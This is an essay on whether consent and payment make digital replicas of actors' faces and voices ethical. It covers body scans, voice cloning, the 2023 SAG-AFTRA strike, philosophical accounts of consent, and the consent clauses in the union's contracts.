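# Can consent and payment legitimize digital replicas of performers and their voices?

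## What digital replicas are and why performers object to them

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real, recognizable person's voice or likeness, used for a performance that the person did not give. For example, a replica can show an actor in a scene the actor never filmed, or read a book aloud in the voice of a narrator who never recorded it. Film crews have altered actors' images by computer for decades. Generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or text after training on a very large number of examples, can now create whole performances from little material and at low cost.

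Performers increasingly license digital replicas of themselves by signing contracts that permit stated uses, usually for money. SAG-AFTRA, the main US union of screen actors, voice actors and other media performers, bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios. The two have fought hard over replicas, but both treat the performer's consent and payment as the test of a fair deal. To judge whether a deal that passes this test answers the ethical objections to replicas or only the financial ones, we first need to know what a replica is and what the objections are.

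### Scans, footage and recordings

Many background actors (extras, who have no lines) first encountered the technology through a body scan. In NPR's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), Alexandria Rubalcaba describes being scanned for the Disney+ series *WandaVision*. After she had worked on the show for four weeks, the crew sent her to a tractor trailer where cameras stood on metal rigs behind glass. For about 15 minutes, she moved her hands out and in, looked one way and the other, and made scared and surprised faces. Dom Lubsey, who has been scanned several times, recalls a large cylinder fitted with hundreds of small cameras, and instructions to cheer, look angry and make war-cry faces. The cameras record the body from all sides, and the expressions show how that person's features move.

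What happens to the pictures afterwards is easier to follow with a little notation. Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build Digital Humans?*, a survey of the research, divide the work into three stages. The builders of a system first train it, once and at great expense, on data from many different people, which gives it general expectations about how humans look and move (a "prior"). Someone then supplies images of one person, and the system produces that person's avatar. In the last stage the user animates the avatar, which the survey writes as

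I = A(C)

Here A is the avatar, C is a set of control signals (a facial expression or body pose, a camera position, and perhaps the lighting), and I is the resulting image. Only A contains information about who the person is, and it is complete before any new performance is made. Whoever holds A can combine it with any C, so one session in front of the cameras can yield any number of new performances without the performer present.

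The prior also explains why a producer can do without the scan. Given studio video from many angles, the system mostly adjusts the avatar until it matches the footage. A single photograph doesn't show the back of the head or the face in any other expression, so the system fills the gaps with what is typical of people in general. These guesses have become good. *FiCA* (2026) presents a system that needs only one casual portrait photo to produce a photorealistic head in five seconds, which a user can then drive in real time through any pose or expression.

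A leading role in a film still takes more. The best-documented case is Val Kilmer, who agreed to play a priest in the independent drama *As Deep as the Grave* but never reached the set because of illness and COVID delays. He died in 2025. Lang (2026) reports in *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film* that the filmmakers built their Kilmer from pictures of him when young, many from the family's archive, as well as footage from his last years and recordings of his voice. The replica appears in roughly an hour and 17 minutes of the film, which runs over three hours. One of the producers puts the cost of the technology in "the thousands". The director spent most of a summer on these scenes, partly because Kilmer looked slightly older in some shots than in others. A Vanity Fair article by Joy Press, excerpted alongside Lang's, adds that in some scenes the replica speaks 1920s Navajo, a language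 Kilmer did not speak.

Replicating a voice takes less source material. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual method, which uses three programs. The first, called the speaker encoder, reduces a recording to a compact numerical summary of what makes the voice distinctive. The second, already trained on other people's speech, combines this summary with a written text and predicts how that voice would say it. The third turns the result into sound. Only the first program uses the performer's recording, and a few seconds are enough.

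Recent tests indicate how much audio a voice clone needs. In tests of *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated how closely the clone resembled the speaker, on a scale that conventionally runs to five. Clones made from two seconds of audio scored 3.87, those from six seconds 4.02 and those from eight seconds 4.03, so the last two seconds added almost nothing. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, accepts 3 to 30 seconds of audio and works best with 20 to 30. With two minutes of audio, its speech was almost entirely garbled, and moderate background noise made it skip between 29% and 49% of the words. These limits are not much of an obstacle to cloning a professional's voice, since a free audiobook sample offers at least half a minute of clean speech.

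A slower method, fine-tuning, continues the system's training on the speaker's own recordings and requires more audio and computing. Sun and colleagues note that quick clones have sometimes been less expressive than models built around one speaker, and that strong accents often require extra data. A clone can be recognizable even if it lacks the expressiveness that an actor might reasonably consider the whole job, and ordinary listeners already struggle to identify clones. In one experiment that the survey reviews, people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and they were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. Listeners did worse than chance in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Short calls from strangers are a hard test, though, and an hour of narration might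 give listeners more chances to notice flaws in a clone.

### Who made the copy, and of whom

The contracts classify replicas by the performer's relation to the production, regardless of technique. An employment-based replica is one a producer makes in connection with hiring the performer for a production. Rubalcaba's is an example, because she was scanned as part of her job on *WandaVision*. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, lists background actors' replicas under a separate name, but they too arise from employment on a particular picture. According to the bulletin, a replica that starts out as employment-based always remains so, even if the producer later wants it for something else.

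The 2026 contract closes a gap in how this category was defined. Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use* reports that the 2023 definition covered replicas made with the performer's "physical participation", which fits a scan but does not obviously fit a copy built from the film's own footage. Under the 2026 contract, a copy that a producer makes from the picture's photography, without a scan, still counts as employment-based, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

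An independently created replica also shows a recognizable performer, but it comes from outside any employment on the production that uses it. The union gives the example of a performer who owns a replica and licenses it to a producer. It is not obvious whether Kilmer's replica fits this category. He never worked on the film, and the material came from elsewhere, but the producers told AP (2026) that he had signed on, and the 2023 definition requires that the performer have no employment arrangement for that picture. The filmmakers say that they followed the union's guidelines, and his estate gave permission and received payment.

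A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks human but is not recognizable as any real person. The standard example is Tilly Norwood, a persona that the company Xicoia launched in 2025. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that replicas and synthetics can do much the same things on screen, but that a producer who uses a replica must ask and pay the performer it depicts. A producer who uses Tilly Norwood has no particular performer to ask or pay, although systems of this kind learn from the performances of many real actors.

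Whether something counts as a digital replica depends on whether the public would recognize someone in it, and people can disagree about that. In 2024, after Scarlett Johansson had turned down a request from OpenAI to voice its assistant, the company released a chatbot voice called Sky that sounded a lot like her in the film *Her*. OpenAI withdrew it after her lawyers contacted the company, as The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) recounts. Sky was a replica if the voice was recognizably Johansson's, but if it merely resembled hers, OpenAI did not need anyone's permission on that ground.

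### The strike of 2023

Replicas became a public issue in July 2023, when SAG-AFTRA's film and television members went on strike. The strike lasted 118 days and was the first by these actors since 1980. Pay was a major issue, especially residuals, the further payments performers receive when a production is reused or shown in new markets. But the dispute that caught the public's attention was about extras.

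At a press conference on July 13, Crabtree-Ireland said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and own the scan, which the studios could then use "for the rest of eternity", as The Express Tribune quoted him. PetaPixel's *Striking Hollywood Actors Fear Their Likeness Being Used by AI Forever* (2023) includes more of the quotation: "on any project they want, with no consent and no compensation". The union's written account, SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, is much the same but gives the pay as half a day's.

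The studios called this false. The AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), issued the same day, said that the current proposal let a company use an extra's replica only in the picture it had hired the extra for. Any other use would require the extra's consent and a separate negotiation, subject to a minimum payment. In a fuller statement five days later, the AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), the studios agreed that generating a new performance from someone's likeness "requires consent and compensation".

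These accounts can't both be accurate descriptions of the same proposal. None of the statements quotes it, and the studios' word "current" leaves open the possibility that an earlier draft was worse, so the statements don't establish that either side lied. The dispute is easier to understand from what each side meant by consent. That August, NPR reported that the studios proposed asking extras for permission once, after hiring them, while the union wanted a new agreement each time a producer used the replica. The studios' proposal seems to conflict with the AMPTP's promise of specific consent to each new use, unless the single request was meant to cover only the original picture. Either way, an extra who has already taken the job is in a poor position to refuse. All five background actors NPR interviewed said that the scans had surprised them and that they feared retaliation if they objected.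 Most also had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

More than half of the union's active members, about 84,200 of 160,000, had done background work at some point, and more than 30,000 had done at least one such job in the previous year. The contract that ended the strike required consent and pay for replicas, with exceptions. Members approved it in December 2023 with 78% of the vote, and Screen Daily reported that its 2026 successor passed with 91.4%.

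### Seven objections

Performers and their allies object to replicas on grounds that often run together in a single speech or letter. Taken apart, there are seven:

1. A replica can appear in work to which the performer never agreed, which is why 5,000 members of Equity, the British performers' union, signed a letter in November 2026 asking for a law against malicious replicas.
2. The performer may get no fair share of what the replica earns or saves: Rubalcaba, whose day rate was $187, expected never to see a payment for hers.
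3. Performers lose control over what audiences see them say and do, including, in the words of Astin, in *Testimony of Sean Astin*, an endorsement of "something you don’t believe in".
4. Some performers agree only because they are afraid to refuse, like the extras who told NPR that casting offices would hear they were difficult and stop hiring them.
5. A replica can take work from people who never licensed anything, among them other actors and also film crews, for whom the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman spoke up in Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract*.
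6. Audiences may believe that a person gave a performance which that person never gave.
7. To sell a replica is to treat a person's identity as a piece of property, and one critic in Press's article recoils from the idea that something so personal could be "dug up and sold".

The seventh and last objection, to performers selling their voice and likeness, is in tension with what many performers ask for. Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, told a House subcommittee that every American deserves to own their voice and likeness "as property". Erik Passoja, an actor who was surprised to find his face on a video game character he had not played, says in LAist's *Some Actors Concerned About AI Provisions In SAG-AFTRA Contract*, "My face, my voice, my movement is mine." Both men want ownership as a defence against people who take these things without asking, but a person can usually also sell what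 they own as property.

Only the second objection is purely financial. A performer could raise any of the other six while collecting a star's fee, and the fifth and sixth come mostly from people who are not parties to the contract. A licence should therefore be judged against all seven.

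## What consent and payment can each make permissible

Suppose an actor lets a producer make a replica of her and have it speak ten scripted lines in a television drama. She reads the lines, signs a licence and receives $3,000. The producer then also uses the replica in an advertisement for a political candidate. Most people would say that the producer has wronged her, and few would change their minds if she received another $3,000 after the broadcast. The second payment doesn't seem to be part of a fair deal as the first did, even though the amounts are the same. Her signature gave the producer permission to use the replica in the drama, but payment alone can't give permission to use it in the advertisement.

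### Consent as a waiver

Philosophers usually treat consent as giving permission or waiving a right, as Ichikawa (2022) notes in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. For example, you have a duty to your neighbour to stay out of her house, and she has a matching claim against you, which she can waive by inviting you in. Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* describes this as releasing someone from a duty.

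Manson points out in *The Scope of Consent* that a person who consents keeps her right and only makes an exception to it, for certain people and certain acts. A patient who consents to surgery on her ear has not consented to surgery on her foot. Likewise, an actor who licenses a replica keeps her claim against every other producer, and against the producer she licenses for every other use. She also needs no particular reason to make the exception. An official has to check a building plan against the rules before approving it, but an actor may license a replica because she admires the script or needs money for a new roof, and she may license or refuse on a whim.

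A licence normally combines this permission with promises. The producer promises to pay, and the actor may promise not to change her mind. Permission and promises are easy to confuse because "agree" can refer to either. In Manson's example, a man who agrees to cut his neighbour's grass has promised to do so, but has not given the neighbour permission to cut the man's own grass.

### When consent is valid

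A signature waives nothing unless the person who gives it is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. These conditions come largely from medicine. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace them from the Nuremberg Code, a response to wartime medical atrocities, through the bioethics of the 1970s and after. (Both work at the AI company Hugging Face.)

Competence to consent depends on the decision. In Manson's example, a person with dementia may be able to decide whether to let a neighbour in, but not whether to have major surgery. Most adult performers are plainly competent to license a replica. Child actors are a harder case, because a parent gives the permission and the child later gains the sole power to give it. Manson raises the same difficulty about the medical treatment of adolescents, where it isn't clear whether the parents' power to consent should end all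 at once or gradually.

Consent is most clearly involuntary when it is given under threat. If a thief forces someone at gunpoint to sign a form giving away a motorbike, the form specifies the motorbike and the thief, but it permits nothing. Manson compares it to a forged theatre ticket, which is for a particular show but is still void. The extras who feared that casting offices would stop hiring them felt weaker pressure, and the motorbike example does not settle whether such pressure also voids consent.

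People overstate the information condition more often than the others. Nobody knows every fact about what they permit, and Manson calls the idea of "fully informed" consent nonsense. A patient who lets a clinician take blood need not know that the syringe came from Scotland. She must know that the clinician will puncture her skin, because that is the kind of act that would wrong her without consent. By this test, the actor must know that the producer will copy her and what the copy will be doing, but not which software will draw her face.

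Danaher and Nyholm (2024) set stricter conditions for consent in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*. They argue that people must know that someone is copying them, who is doing it and why. People should also have the right to see or interact with the duplicate before anyone else does, and to veto its release. Any planned change in its form or use would require fresh consent. The preview matters because people can't easily predict from a description how it will feel to watch themselves say things they never said.

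Later regret does not undo valid consent. If the drama turns out to be dreadful, the actor may wish she had refused, but the producer has not wronged her by using the replica as they agreed.

### What the actor permitted

The scope of a consent is the set of acts it permits. Dougherty argues in *The Permissive Intention Principle* that controlling whether you consent has little value unless you also control what you consent to. The power to consent would therefore be worth little to an actor who could only say yes or no to "being replicated."

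Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent. Some hold that it depends on what the consenting person intends, whether or not she expresses it. Others treat consent as a public act, like a promise or a command, so an unspoken reservation does not limit it. Dougherty is closer to the second group, since he favours the view that scope depends on the available evidence of what the person intended.

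These views give different results when a performer has an unusual objection. Suppose that the actor cannot bear smoking, and that her replica speaks its ten lines while holding a cigarette. She could easily have ruled this out but did not. The producer wrongs her, though perhaps blamelessly, if her consent depends on her intentions, but not if consent is public. The public view fits written licences better, since a producer cannot respect a limit that nobody has mentioned, but it requires performers to foresee their own objections.

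The political advertisement is an easier case. The actor did not intend to permit it, and nothing she signed or said suggested that she did, so it falls outside her consent on all of these accounts. This is true even if the replica speaks exactly the ten lines she approved. She may have permitted those lines in a drama, where audiences attribute them to a character, but viewers of the advertisement will attribute them to her.

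The licence listed the ten lines but not where the replica would speak them, and that omission does not excuse the producer. Manson observes that people communicate against a background of shared practice, and that anyone who means to depart from it should say so. A shopper who asks for five red apples need not add that they should be fresh. Likewise, when a drama producer asks for lines from a drama script, both sides assume the lines are for the drama. The producer planned to use them elsewhere, and so had a duty to mention it.

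### Consent to outputs nobody can yet describe

The harder case is a licence that does mention such uses, or that covers "any purpose". Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can give informed consent to what a generative system may produce, a difficulty they call the scope problem. They imagine a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and permits its use in audiobooks. Once trained, the model could also produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. They argue that the actor cannot foresee or evaluate all these outputs, so the consent cannot be properly informed.

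They add two more problems, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap. The temporality problem is that consent is given at one moment but its effects continue indefinitely. The recordings influence the model's internal settings and are very hard to extract afterwards, developers keep modifying the model, and its outputs may become training material for other models, so withdrawing consent achieves little. The autonomy trap is that a free choice can reduce a person's later freedom. The performer authorizes a system that may later say things contrary to her values, and other people will attribute the words to her.

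People often consent to open-ended uses of their image or work, and few would consider that consent void because they could not foresee the details. A photographer's model signs a release without knowing which picture a magazine will choose, how it will crop the picture or what will appear beside it. A film actor performs without knowing which takes the editor will use, or whether the editor will cut her speech in half or place her startled look after a line she never heard.

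This reply rests on Manson's account of broad consent. If you lend someone your camera, you don't know what pictures they will take, and if you lend your car, the borrower doesn't have to phone you at every junction. Such consent is broad because it permits an indefinitely large number of acts, but it is not open, because those acts must fall within a boundary. Manson applies the point to biobanks, whose stored human tissue and data researchers reuse for projects no one had thought of when the donors signed. A donor can permit research in general without permitting the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police or an insurance company.

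This answers much of the scope problem. Whoever holds a replica can make it say anything, but that does not give them permission to do so. The voice actor permitted audiobooks, and someone might use the model to produce hate speech in the actor's voice instead. That risk does not show that the consent to audiobooks was defective, just as the risk that a borrower will run someone over does not show that the owner's permission to drive the car was defective.

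But the comparison with editing is weaker than it looks, because an editor works with things the actor actually did in front of a camera. The actor knows roughly what she said and how she behaved, so the footage limits what the film can show her doing, even if her contract is loosely worded. With a replica, only the wording of the licence limits what she can be shown doing, and a clause permitting "any purpose" removes that limit too. An actor who agrees to such a clause has almost no idea what she is permitting, whereas a donor who agrees to "medical research" has some. Broad modelling releases don't justify the clause, since a release that allowed a company to show the model confessing to a crime would be just as doubtful.

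The disagreement is also about what standard consent must meet. Manson distinguishes consent from *informed* consent, which requires doctors and researchers to give people a good deal of specific information before asking for their agreement. Pistilli and Trevelin start from informed consent in medicine and from European data protection law, under which consent must be specific to each purpose and people may withdraw it at any time. A broad licence might be valid as ordinary consent and still fail this stricter standard. Whether the medical standard should apply to replicas depends on how much a performer stands to lose, and more seems to be at stake in the use of a person's public voice and face than in the loan of a camera.

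The temporality problem is more severe for some kinds of replica than for others. A company can delete the numerical summary behind a quick voice clone, but removing a performer's influence is much harder if the company also used the recordings to train the underlying system. "Machine unlearning" techniques divide training data into separate portions so that engineers can remove some of it and retrain only part of the model. Pistilli and Trevelin note that these techniques are costly at large scale and cannot recall material already in circulation.

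The autonomy trap is only partly an objection to consent, because people reduce their own later freedom whenever they promise something or sell a house, and a right to make binding decisions would be worth little if they couldn't. The objection still applies to the risk that a replica will attribute strange words to the performer, which a narrow licence reduces and a broad one increases. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves see promise in treating consent as a waiver of expectations that society has already settled. Legislators, unions and companies would first establish what nobody may do with a replica by default, and each performer would then decide which of these protections to relax.

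### Claims that the actor cannot waive

If consent is a waiver of one's own claims, it leaves other people's claims untouched. Manson gives the example of parents, who can permit a doctor to treat their own child but not the child next door. The actor can release the producer from duties owed to her, but not from whatever the producer owes the rest of the cast or from any duty not to deceive voters.

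Few philosophers have given consent a larger role than Nozick (1974), but even he recognizes a limit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he pictures each person's rights as a boundary around them and writes that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". In his view, a person may choose to do anything to himself, or permit others to do it, unless he already has an obligation to a third party not to allow it. For example, an actor may have promised her fellow union members not to license replicas below a certain fee. She can still waive her own claims against a producer who offers less, but she would break her promise to the members by doing so.

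Being affected by a replica does not by itself give someone a claim. An actor who loses a part to a more talented rival loses something valuable, but nobody has wronged him. Showing that replicas wrong other performers or audiences requires a separate argument about what producers owe them. The waiver view establishes that the replicated performer's consent does not rebut that argument, however carefully she read the contract and however much she earned.

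### Three jobs for one payment

Payment in a replica deal can compensate the performer for a loss, buy her permission or give her a share of the gain. A single payment often does all three.

Some figures help to separate these. Suppose that $1,000 is the least the actor would accept for the ten lines. It would make up for an afternoon in the scanning booth and the work she will miss because the replica is doing it. Suppose also that the producer would pay up to $5,000, since the alternative is to bring her and a crew back for another day. Nozick writes $m for the seller's minimum and $n for the buyer's maximum. At any price p between them, both sides come out ahead:

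actor's gain = p − m

producer's gain = n − p

The total gain is n − m, which is $4,000 here, regardless of the price. At a price of $3,000, the performer and producer split the gain evenly, and at $1,000 the producer gets all of it.

Strictly speaking, compensation covers only m. Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than she would have been if the other party had not acted. A rule that let anyone use a replica provided they fully compensated the performer would therefore fix every price at m. The user would keep the whole gain, and the performer could never profit from her own likeness. Nozick thought this an unfair and arbitrary way to divide the benefits of an exchange.

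The definition also shows that compensation is poorly suited to the political advertisement. The actor would have turned down the job, so she has not lost a fee. If audiences desert her, she may lose future work, and money can make up for that. But she also minds being seen to support a candidate she may despise. The producer would have to pay enough that she considers herself no worse off than if she had not appeared in the advertisement, and there may be no such sum.

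A producer who buys permission offers payment before using the replica, and the performer can refuse. The money gives her a reason to consent, but only her consent releases the producer from the duty not to use her replica. A performer who lets students use her replica in a film for free releases them just as completely. Payment can affect the permission if she makes it a condition ("you may use the replica once you have paid me"). A producer who then uses the replica and never pays has both broken a promise and acted without consent.

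### Why the producer has to ask first

Legal theorists have a pair of terms for the difference between buying a permission and paying for a loss. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, consider how the law can protect something to which a person has a right, such as a house or freedom from injury. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price that the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a value that a court or some other official body sets, and the holder cannot complain that she would have asked for more. In the words of *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), people who want the thing badly enough "can compel transfers to themselves and pay damages". (There are also inalienable rights, whose sale the law forbids even between a willing buyer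 and a willing seller.)

Calabresi and Melamed show why every legal system needs some liability rules, which require compensation but not consent. They imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could make everyone better off. But the sale may never happen, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the extra $2 million. If the government can take the land and pay its assessed value, the town gets its park. Similarly, drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit, so the law lets people drive and makes those who cause injuries pay.

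Neither reason applies to a replica of a particular performer. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a thief, unlike a careless driver, knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. A producer who makes a replica also knows whose face it will have, because that face is the reason for making it, and there is usually one person to ask. Asking takes little effort, and a producer who skips it and pays later has chosen to avoid a possible refusal.

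If OpenAI's Sky voice was recognizably Scarlett Johansson's, a liability rule would have let the company use it despite her refusal, as long as it paid what a court thought the voice was worth. Under a property rule, the company would have needed her consent.

Calabresi and Melamed mostly give economic reasons for preferring property rules in such cases. A court's valuation only approximates what something is worth to its owner, so a forced transfer may destroy more value than it creates. The ethical reason is that a performer has an interest in deciding what she appears to say, and a liability rule compensates her without protecting that interest. The right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice, reflects both concerns. Post and Rothman's *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* divides it into separate rights of performance,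 commercial value, control and dignity. Damages at the market rate can restore commercial value but not control, so the actor is still wronged after receiving the second $3,000.

The case for liability rules is stronger when a company trains a system on recordings of many thousands of speakers and the system's output resembles none of them. That looks more like the park, where there are many owners and each has a small stake. But accepting pay-later arrangements for training is no reason to accept them for replicas, because a replica singles out one person.

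### Consent at a poor price

A property rule gives the performer a veto but does not guarantee her a good price. Calabresi and Melamed say that once the state has decided who holds the right, it lets the parties decide for themselves what it is worth. If the actor accepts $1,001 for the ten lines, she has consented and gained $1, while the producer gains $3,999.

The waiver view implies that the producer does not wrong the performer by using her replica, provided that her consent was valid. But the bargain may still have been unfair. Her consent removed her objection to the use of her likeness, but she can still object to the terms of the deal. Philosophers use the term "exploitation" for taking unfair advantage of someone who agrees and benefits.

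Whether there is any such complaint depends on whether some divisions of the gain are unfair in themselves. Nozick rejects a rule that always favours the buyer, but says that we lack an acceptable theory of the fair price. That doesn't seem enough to show that all freely agreed prices are equally good. We also lack an agreed theory of how much a parent owes a child, and some parents clearly give too little. But a low price can't be the whole of the wrong, since a performer can give a replica to a student film for nothing. It also matters why the performer accepted so little. Alexandria Rubalcaba expected never to see a payment for her *WandaVision* scan, but she did not mean it as a gift to Disney.

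### Five conditions for a permissible duplicate

Suppose now that the consent is valid and the price is fair. Danaher and Nyholm, two philosophers who set out to find a principle that people with different ethical views could accept, would still want to know more. Their subject is wider than film replicas. A "personalised digital duplicate", in their terms, is a partial recreation of a real person that can act to some degree on its own, such as a chatbot that answers in a professor's style, though they also count computer-made actors in the *Star Wars* films. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle" declares the creation and use of a duplicate permissible if five conditions hold:

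1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, and can withdraw that consent.
2. It has at least some positive value that others could recognize, which rules out a fraudster's profit.
3. People who interact with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks of harm.
5. The situation does not call for the real person to be present.

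They consider these five conditions jointly sufficient, so a duplicate that meets them all is permissible, though not necessarily a good idea. A duplicate that fails one may still be permissible on other grounds. Their model case is DigiDan, a chatbot that researchers trained to write like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his explicit consent. They think DigiDan meets the conditions, although Dennett himself wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people" because of the danger to trust and freedom.

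Payment is not one of the five conditions, although the first harm Danaher and Nyholm describe is an employer copying a worker and extracting the value of the work without acknowledgment or pay. Fair payment could therefore help meet the fourth condition by reducing that harm. But an unpaid volunteer's duplicate can meet all five conditions, and no fee can make up for failing one of them.

They expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet. Digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy, as record companies discovered when music went online. An actor may trust the producer who scans her, but her consent does not stop an employee or a hacker from copying the file.

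The remaining conditions help to assess a variation on the political advertisement. Suppose that the actor, for a large fee, had permitted the replica to endorse any candidate the producer chose. She could not then complain that the producer used her likeness without permission. Viewers might still complain, because an endorsement is valuable as evidence of what a person believes, and she could sign the licence without supporting the candidate or even knowing who it would be. Labelling the figure as a replica would satisfy the third condition but might not satisfy the fifth, because viewers would know that the actor was not speaking but would still have to guess what she thinks. The case would be different if she had chosen the candidate and approved the words, since the message would then be hers even though a replica delivered it.

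*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group of 23 that includes Nyholm, proposes a looser framework based on harm and proportionality. Permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access are supporting values, and the weight of each may vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. The paper is chiefly about simulations of people's minds, so its framework fits replicas of a face or voice imperfectly. Its flexibility makes sense for a classroom simulation of a historical figure, whom nobody can ask and whom it may not harm. It is much less helpful to a producer who can ask a living actor, because going ahead without permission would be hard to call proportionate.

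## How screen actors' contracts obtain consent

In US film and television, producers obtain consent to digital replicas largely through paperwork. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), the contract that followed the strike, sets out what the producer of a feature film or scripted series must tell performers, what performers must sign, and when. In June 2026, members ratified a successor that keeps this procedure but changes parts of it. Under both contracts, a producer who scans a performer needs her consent twice, first to make the replica and then to use it.

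### Hiring, scanning and coming back

Suppose the actor from the political advertisement plays a part in the drama herself, and the producer wants to scan her so that a replica can deliver ten more lines. The producer must tell her about the scan at least 48 hours ahead, or when she is hired, if that is less than 48 hours before the scan. She must then agree to it, either in a separate document or in a clause of her employment contract that she signs or initials in addition to signing the contract as a whole.

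The consent must also be "clear and conspicuous". According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the union's answers to members' questions about the 2023 deal, the wording must be understandable and stand out, for example through bold type, capitals or a separate rider. Some performers had earlier found permission to use their "simulated likeness and voice" in the fine print of their contracts. The union considers such clauses void but admitted that it had no arbitration decision to confirm this.

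The union tells members that producers must get their consent 48 hours before a scan, but the contract requires only notice by that deadline. A producer who announces the scan on Monday could apparently hand over the consent form on Wednesday, with the camera crew waiting. The actor would have had two days to call her agent, which is a real improvement on learning about the scan on set, but refusing at that point would still be awkward.

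To use the replica in new footage or sound for the drama, the producer needs the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", in addition to her consent to the scan. Both consents can go into the employment contract, so she may give them on the day she is hired by initialling one page twice. One signature can cover every use that the description mentions, and the producer has to ask again only for a use that goes beyond it.

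To use the replica in another production, or in "any other field or medium", the producer must negotiate separately, describe the new use and get her signature before the use begins. The producer generally cannot ask for this consent when first hiring her. The political advertisement is plainly another medium, so a producer who put the replica in it without asking would break the contract as well as wrong her. The rule also prohibits the perpetual use of scans that the union accused the studios of seeking in 2023.

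Producers may ask for consent early only when they hire an actor for a project in a planned group, such as a trilogy. The actor can then consent to all three films at once if the producer identifies each film and describes the replica's part in it. Her consent for a later film counts only if the producer also employs her in that film, or if she has died before its production begins. Without this condition, a producer could hire her for the first film and use only her replica in the sequels. SAG-AFTRA applies the same exception to television series. The studio must identify each episode and describe how it will use the replica in each, which will often be impossible before the writers have finished.

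### Background actors

Extras get the same 48 hours' notice, and they too must sign or initial separately, though the signature may go on the voucher that serves as their employment paperwork. An extra booked the evening before a shoot learns about the scan in the booking call. The notice rule should end the surprise scans that extras described to NPR, but extras who take work at short notice may have only a few hours to think.

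The rule on consent to using a replica in later productions is stricter for extras than for principal performers, the actors with speaking or other featured parts. A producer may never ask an extra for this consent at the time of employment, even for a trilogy. But the rule for extras does not repeat the requirement that consent to a later production be in a signed document. It is unclear whether this omission was intentional. If a producer and an extra disagreed about what she had accepted over the phone, they would have little evidence to show an arbitrator.

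The contract also forbids some uses of an extra's replica. Producers may not use replicas to fill the required number of union positions for a scene, or to avoid hiring the person depicted. SAG-AFTRA explains that a producer who would have hired an extra for a week cannot hire her only for the scan and use the replica for the rest of the week. Neither rule has an exception for extras who consent, which makes sense for the first rule because the positions belong to other people as much as to the person scanned.

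None of this applies to "tiling", an older technique in which the crew films a small group in several parts of the frame and combines the shots to look like a crowd.

### Replicas from outside the production

An independently created replica involves no employment and usually no scan, so there is nothing to give 48 hours' notice of. The producer must bargain with the performer and get her signed consent, again with a reasonably specific description, before "exploitation" of the replica. Because the deadline is the replica's use rather than its creation, a producer could apparently build one from existing footage and see how it looks before asking for consent.

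The definition is also limited to replicas that the producer intends to be recognizable, so an accidental lookalike does not count. The replica must also appear as a character "and not as the natural performer himself/herself". Under this clause, a producer needs a famous comedian's consent to cast his replica as a bus driver, but not to have the replica appear as the comedian himself, though state law may still give the comedian a claim.

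A related clause covers AI-generated characters with features taken from real actors. If a producer types an actor's name and a facial feature into a generative system, and the resulting character has recognizably that actor's eyes, nose, mouth or ears, the producer needs the actor's consent. A character with one actor's eyes and another's mouth requires consent from both. The clause applies only if the prompt includes the actor's name, so it does not require consent from a producer who gets the same eyes by describing them.

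### When producers need not ask

Producers do not need an actor's consent to use an employment-based replica, or to alter a recorded performance, if the result "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Many of these changes are harmless. For example, if an actor stumbles over a word and cannot return to re-record it, the producer can use her replica to supply the word she meant to say.

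The "or" is a problem because, read literally, it lets footage match the script without matching anything the actor did, and the producer controls the script. Suppose an actor plays a scene in which her character apologizes. The writers later turn the apology into a threat, and the producer has her replica deliver the new lines as written. Under the 2023 wording, the producer could argue that this needed no consent.

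Producers may also make a long list of editing changes without asking, including changes to make-up, wardrobe, timing, continuity, pitch and background noise. The list includes changes for broadcasting standards, which must meet a stricter standard, and changes for a film's rating, which must open it to a wider audience, so a producer may replace a swear word with a mild one but not the reverse. It also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", without any such limit. A producer with a replica can adjust dialogue by adding words the actor never spoke, which an editor cannot do by cutting recordings.

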